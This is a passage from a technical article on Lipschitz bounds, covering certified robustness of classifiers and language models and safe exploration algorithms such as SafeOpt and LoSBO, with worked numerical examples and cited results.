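With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The guarantee is only probabilistic because the program has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples.

Smoothing works with any base classifier, including large networks that have no useful Lipschitz bound. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues credited it with the best certified ℓ2 accuracy on ImageNet at the time. But Hu and colleagues note that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 images.

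Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compared a Lipschitz network with smoothing on street scenes, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. For comparable certificates, the Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster. It certified a 1,024 × 1,024 image in less than 0.1 seconds. To bound the number of pixels whose class an attack of size ε can change, their method sorts the pixels by certified radius and counts how many squared radii, smallest first, it can add without the total exceeding ε². If the smallest radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, an attack of size 0.5 can change at most two pixels, because 0.3² + 0.4² already equals 0.5².

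### Does the constraint cost expressive power?

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself restrict which labels a classifier can assign. Dividing the scores of any classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, an observation that *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites from *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022). The division doesn't change the order of the scores, so every decision boundary stays in the same place. The constraint does limit the margins. If two images of different classes are 0.2 apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than 0.2 under any method, since the two certified regions would otherwise overlap.

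The way a network enforces the constraint can restrict the functions it represents much more than the constraint itself does. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and an ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer sends x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope.

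No choice of weights lets a norm-constrained ReLU network approximate |x|. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) credit this result to Huster and colleagues (2018) and prove a more general one about exact representation in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and each activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on one unit at a time. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The gradient keeps that length only if no layer shrinks it. A ReLU unit preserves the gradient only while its input is positive, so every unit that affects the output must stay on for all inputs, which makes the network linear.

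Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, a network can send x to (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtract the second value from the first with weights of 1/√2. This gives exactly |x|, and both layers have norm 1. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for ℓ∞ and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2.

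ReLU can also work if the network has residual connections. For example, the layer x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent result for functions with several outputs, such as the score lists of most classifiers. These theorems also put no limit on network size, so they don't predict how accurate a trained network will be.

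The problem is harder in ℓ∞. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most 1. If a unit should detect whether any of d inputs is on and treats them all alike, each weight can be at most 1/d, so one input can change the result by only 1/d. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some simple datasets of this kind, no network made of such layers and elementwise activations can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d) on all the data, or about 0.0006 with 784 inputs. A 1-Lipschitz nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a radius of 1/2.

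One solution is to include operations such as the maximum, which responds fully to a single input. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector, and two layers of such units can represent any Boolean function. Randomized smoothing doesn't avoid the difficulty, because for inputs of dimension d it gives no useful ℓ∞ guarantee beyond a radius on the order of 1/√d.

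### Attention and language models

Transformers are another obstacle because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, R and −R, and all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. For the token at 0, all three weights are equal, so its output is 0. If the token moves slightly towards R, the weights shift towards R too, and its output rises (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the token moves, which is 67 times as fast for R = 10 and 6,667 times for R = 100.

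Newhouse and colleagues made the constant finite by limiting the size of the vectors inside the network. They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, reduced the attention scores, and removed layer normalization, which can be arbitrarily steep. Like Cisse and colleagues, they replaced the sums in residual connections with weighted averages. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, predicted the next token with 60% accuracy.

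The method didn't scale well to internet text. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant may be far smaller, because the largest value inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

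Certifying only part of a transformer is easier than certifying all of it. *WARP* (2026) corrects a language classifier's mistakes by changing the weights of one layer near the output, then applies the margin certificate to that layer and the ones after it. The guarantee covers small changes to the vector that enters the repaired layer, but it doesn't translate into a number of words an attacker could change.

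Changes to text are naturally measured in edits. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It is a metric, as Luo and colleagues note, so the general definition of a Lipschitz constant applies. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used this distance to certify convolutional text classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They bound how much one edit can change the sequence of character vectors, multiply that by a bound for each later layer, and divide the margin by the product. The result, rounded down, is the number of edits that provably can't change the prediction.

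On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Each certificate needs a single forward pass and holds with certainty, but the method doesn't cover attention.

Other methods for text rely on random sampling. *RS-Del* (2023) classifies many copies of the input, each with random parts deleted, and takes a vote. Edits can affect a vote only if at least one remains after deletion. If each character is deleted with probability q, r edits can lower the winning class's probability by at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.9, a winning probability of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the certificate covers up to five edits, but each vote uses only about a tenth of the text. *CluCERT* (2025) applies a similar calculation to large language models and counts changed words. Both guarantees hold only at a chosen confidence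 level.

A few edits can still change what a text means. *AdaptDel* (2025), another method based on random deletion, acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", and a classifier with a certified radius of one edit must give both the same label.

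## Safe exploration with a Lipschitz bound

Safe exploration is the problem of improving an unknown system by testing it, without letting any test cross a safety limit. For example, an engineer tuning a flying robot wants to find better settings, but a single bad setting can crash it.

A Lipschitz bound L can certify untested settings much as it certifies a classifier's predictions. A classifier's bound can be computed from its weights, but in safe exploration the function describes real-world behavior, such as a robot's tracking accuracy for each controller setting or a patient's response to each treatment. L can't be computed from such a function, so it has to be assumed, and the guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

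Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, posed the problem with a finite set of settings, an unknown function f that gives each setting's value, and a limit h. In each round, the algorithm picks a setting and observes its value with noise. It should find the setting with the highest value without ever picking one whose true value is below h. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful.

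### Gaussian process confidence intervals

Because measurements are noisy, the algorithm needs a lower bound on the true value at each tested setting. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed, gets this bound from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any trial, the user chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. The kernel's length-scale determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After each measurement, the process gives every setting a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and larger far from them. The confidence interval is μ ± βσ. With μ = 1.5, σ = 0.25 and β = 2, it runs from 1 to 2.

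The difficulty lies in choosing β. For a normal distribution, β = 2 covers about 95% of the probability at one setting, but the chance of a miss somewhere among thousands of settings and many rounds can be much higher. A β that covers all of them at once requires a known bound on the function's RKHS norm (short for reproducing kernel Hilbert space). This norm measures how complicated f is by the kernel's standards, and for common kernels it is large for functions that oscillate rapidly. If B bounds the squared norm and δ is the allowed probability of failure, Sui and colleagues use

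β² = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ),

where t is the round and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the function. Even if γ were only 1, β would exceed 300 by the tenth round with δ = 0.01.

### How SafeOpt expands its safe set

SafeOpt starts from a few settings that the user already knows to be safe. In each round it does the following:

1. Update every setting's confidence interval, keeping only the part that lies inside all its earlier intervals. Call the two ends ℓ(x) and u(x).
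2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Find the possible maximizers, which are the safe settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest ℓ in the safe set.
4. Find the expanders, which are the safe settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value were as high as u(x).
5. Test the maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

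Suppose the safety limit is 0 and the lower bound at x = 0 is 1. If we assume L = 2, SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 0.5 away. But if the true constant is 4, the value at 0.5 may be −1, so SafeOpt could certify and test an unsafe setting. Assuming L = 10 avoids this, but then SafeOpt certifies only settings up to 0.1 away. If the available settings are 0.2 apart, it can add none of them and never explores beyond the starting point. A bound that is too high can therefore stop SafeOpt from collecting the data it needs to continue, whereas for a classifier it only shrinks the certified radius.

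With a suitable L, the safe set grows in stages. If a trial at 0.5 gives a lower bound of 1.4, L = 2 certifies settings up to 1.2. Expanders matter because settings at the edge of the safe set often have low values, so an algorithm that looks only for high values may not test them. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the safe setting with the highest u(x). In some runs, the simpler method did not explore the edge and got stuck at a local optimum.

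### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe under these assumptions:

- The set of settings is finite.
- f is Lipschitz continuous, and the user knows a valid L.
- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most a known number B.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, and its size never exceeds a known bound.
- The initial safe set isn't empty, and every setting in it is safe.
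- The algorithm uses the β given by the formula above.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt tests is safe, and after enough rounds the value of its best choice is within ε of the best reachable value. The number of rounds needed is the smallest t for which t/(β²γ) is at least C(N + 1)/ε², where N is the number of reachable settings and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε quadruples the value that t/(β²γ) must reach.

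A setting is reachable if repeated use of step 2 could certify it, starting from the initial safe set. The best setting overall may not be reachable. Suppose the settings from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are safe, but those in between are not, and exploration starts at 0. If the measurement at 1 certified the setting at 2, it would also certify everything between them, because those settings are closer. But the settings in between are unsafe, so with a valid L, no measurement in the first interval can certify a setting in the second. *GoSafe* (2021) notes that earlier uses of SafeOpt in robotics considered the controller's settings but not the robot's state. A method that also tracks the state can switch to a backup controller during a trial.

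In one test, Sui and colleagues had the algorithms recommend films from a set of recorded ratings, with the average rating as the minimum safe rating. An ordinary optimizer soon recommended a film below this minimum, while SafeOpt very rarely did. The researchers also tested SafeOpt on random functions drawn from the Gaussian process itself, and estimated L from the gradients of several such functions. L can't be estimated this way for a real system, because there are no other functions to draw.

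### Tuning a quadrotor without L

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the quadrotor. In each trial the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre. The safety limit ruled out settings that performed significantly worse than the initial ones. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without testing any setting below the limit. According to the paper, an ordinary optimizer would have started with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, and that combination makes the quadrotor unstable.

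The modified algorithm didn't use L, which Berkenkamp and colleagues regarded as an additional tuning parameter. It counted a setting as safe if the setting's own lower bound, with β = 2, was above the limit. It still relied on an assumption about steepness, because the kernel's prior standard deviation and length-scale together imply how fast f is likely to change. The researchers chose both before the first flight. They set the length-scale to 0.05 because they thought a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in either number in a setting could lead to very different performance.

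The trials showed that the method can work on hardware, but 30 flights can't establish a low failure rate. If each flight independently had a 5% chance of crossing the limit, 30 safe flights in a row would still happen about 21% of the time.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) proved in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that dropping L preserves the safety guarantee as long as the confidence intervals are valid. Without L, it is hard to prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. The paper also argues that a wrong L can itself lead to excessive caution or unsafe trials, and that a kernel is more intuitive to specify. Because safety depends on the confidence intervals, the weak point is the hand-set β. According to the paper, a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each round, not over the whole run.

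### Lyapunov functions and the states between grid points

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate experiment. A robot that learns while it moves must also avoid states from which it can't recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) handles this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the controller lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, the set of these states is a region of attraction, which means the system can't leave it and eventually settles at the goal.

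The true dynamics are partly unknown, so a Gaussian process supplies a confidence interval for the next state. A Lipschitz bound for v turns this into an interval for the next value of v. The algorithm would still have to check infinitely many states, so it checks only a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point in the region, v must fall by more than L_Δ · τ, where

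L_Δ = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here L_v, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz bounds for v, for the dynamics, and for the policy that picks an action in each state. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π · τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1) · τ in the ℓ1 distance. The dynamics can multiply this change by up to L_f, and the Lyapunov function can multiply the result by up to L_v. The last term covers the change in v at the starting state. If L_v = L_f = 1, L_π = 3 and τ = 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.05 at every grid point.

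The policy in the experiment was a small ReLU network, so L_π can be computed from its weights, as a classifier's Lipschitz bound can. L_f has to be assumed because it also covers the unknown part of the dynamics.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that must balance upright. The motor was too weak to bring the rod back up once it tilted past a certain angle. The algorithm began with a model that underestimated the mass and left out friction, and with a policy that worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the estimated region of attraction had grown and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning. But the researchers again fixed β at 2 because the theoretical intervals were too wide for efficient learning, so the high-probability guarantee applies to each state separately, not to all states at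 once.

### What hand-set intervals cost

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, even though these algorithms are meant for systems where any safety violation has serious consequences. Users can't tune β by trial and error either, because each error would be a safety violation, which the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

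Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect using 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and computed the intervals with β = 2. On average, the function left its interval somewhere in 27% of the sets, although the rate varied greatly between functions.

They then ran several algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The table includes SafeOpt with β = 2, SafeOpt with a β calculated from a norm bound, and LoSBO, their own alternative. The performance scale runs from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's true maximum.

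| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

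A valid β removed the violations, but 30% of the runs never started even when the norm bound was exactly right. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the right bound. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. A generous guess doesn't solve this either, as the row for a bound of 20 shows.

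LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, rests safety on L and a noise bound E alone. After measuring y at x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the value at x′ can be lower by at most L · d(x, x′), so x′ is safe if y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. With y = 1.1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, this certifies every setting within a distance of 0.5 from x. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to test next, but a poor β can now only make the search inefficient. If L and E are valid, the guarantee holds with certainty.

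The argument also covers functions that aren't Lipschitz, as long as there is a known limit on how much they can change over a given distance. For example, √x changes by at most √d over a distance d, so √d can replace L · d.

LoSBO's zero violations follow from its proof and don't show that it would be safe on a real system. Fiedler and colleagues computed the Lipschitz bound L from the target function itself, on a fine grid, and added 10%. They also chose noise that stayed within a known range, whereas Gaussian noise has no upper limit and therefore no valid noise bound E. There is no proof that LoSBO explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments.

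### Where L could come from

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or from a high-fidelity simulation. Engineers can often say how sensitive a system is to a change in its settings, which makes L much easier to judge than an RKHS norm. Unsafe trials do no harm in a simulation, but the resulting L is valid for the real system only if that system is no steeper than the simulated one.

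Estimating L on the real system is circular, because every trial must be safe and certifying a trial as safe requires L. Sampled slopes can also be lower than L, as they are for networks, and safe exploration makes this worse by limiting samples to the region already certified as safe. For example, if a machine's performance is constant for settings from 0 to 0.5 and then drops with a slope of 20, trials below 0.5 will all give a slope of zero.

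Trials can, however, prove that an assumed L is too low. If two measurements differ by more than L · d + 2E, either L or E is wrong. Measurements that agree with L don't prove that it is high enough, because the function may be steeper in regions without trials.

Another option is to avoid specifying L separately. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* says that most methods use their regularity assumptions in a way that adds a "critical hyperparameter". Its method instead uses the Gaussian process directly to select safe, informative trials. The kernel then encodes the assumption about steepness, as in the quadrotor trials.

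### Tuning many settings at once

SafeOpt has to check every setting on a grid. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical beyond about three parameters. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, needs no grid. LoSBO's rule guarantees safety within a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around each measured setting, so LoS-GP-UCB can search each ball with standard optimization methods. It performed only slightly worse than LoSBO on functions of one variable, and they also ran it on test functions with two, six and ten variables.

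This makes the computation manageable, but each trial still certifies only a small region. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 can cover 20% of the range of a single parameter, but less than a billionth of the space of ten parameters. The algorithm only has to find a safe route to a good setting, not cover the whole space, but with a large L that route can still take many short steps.

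A finer grid also weakens SafeOpt's guarantee, because the number of rounds in its theorem grows with the number of reachable settings. For robots that move through an unknown environment, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, proved a limit on the number of measurements that doesn't depend on the grid. Their method assumes that the robot's dynamics are known but the safety constraint, such as the location of obstacles, is not. The robot enters only places from which it can return to a known safe region, and a known Lipschitz bound on the constraint lets it certify more of the space after each measurement. They demonstrated the method with a car model among complicated obstacles. The method's confidence intervals still require a known bound on the constraint's RKHS norm, which Fiedler and colleagues argue engineers can't supply.
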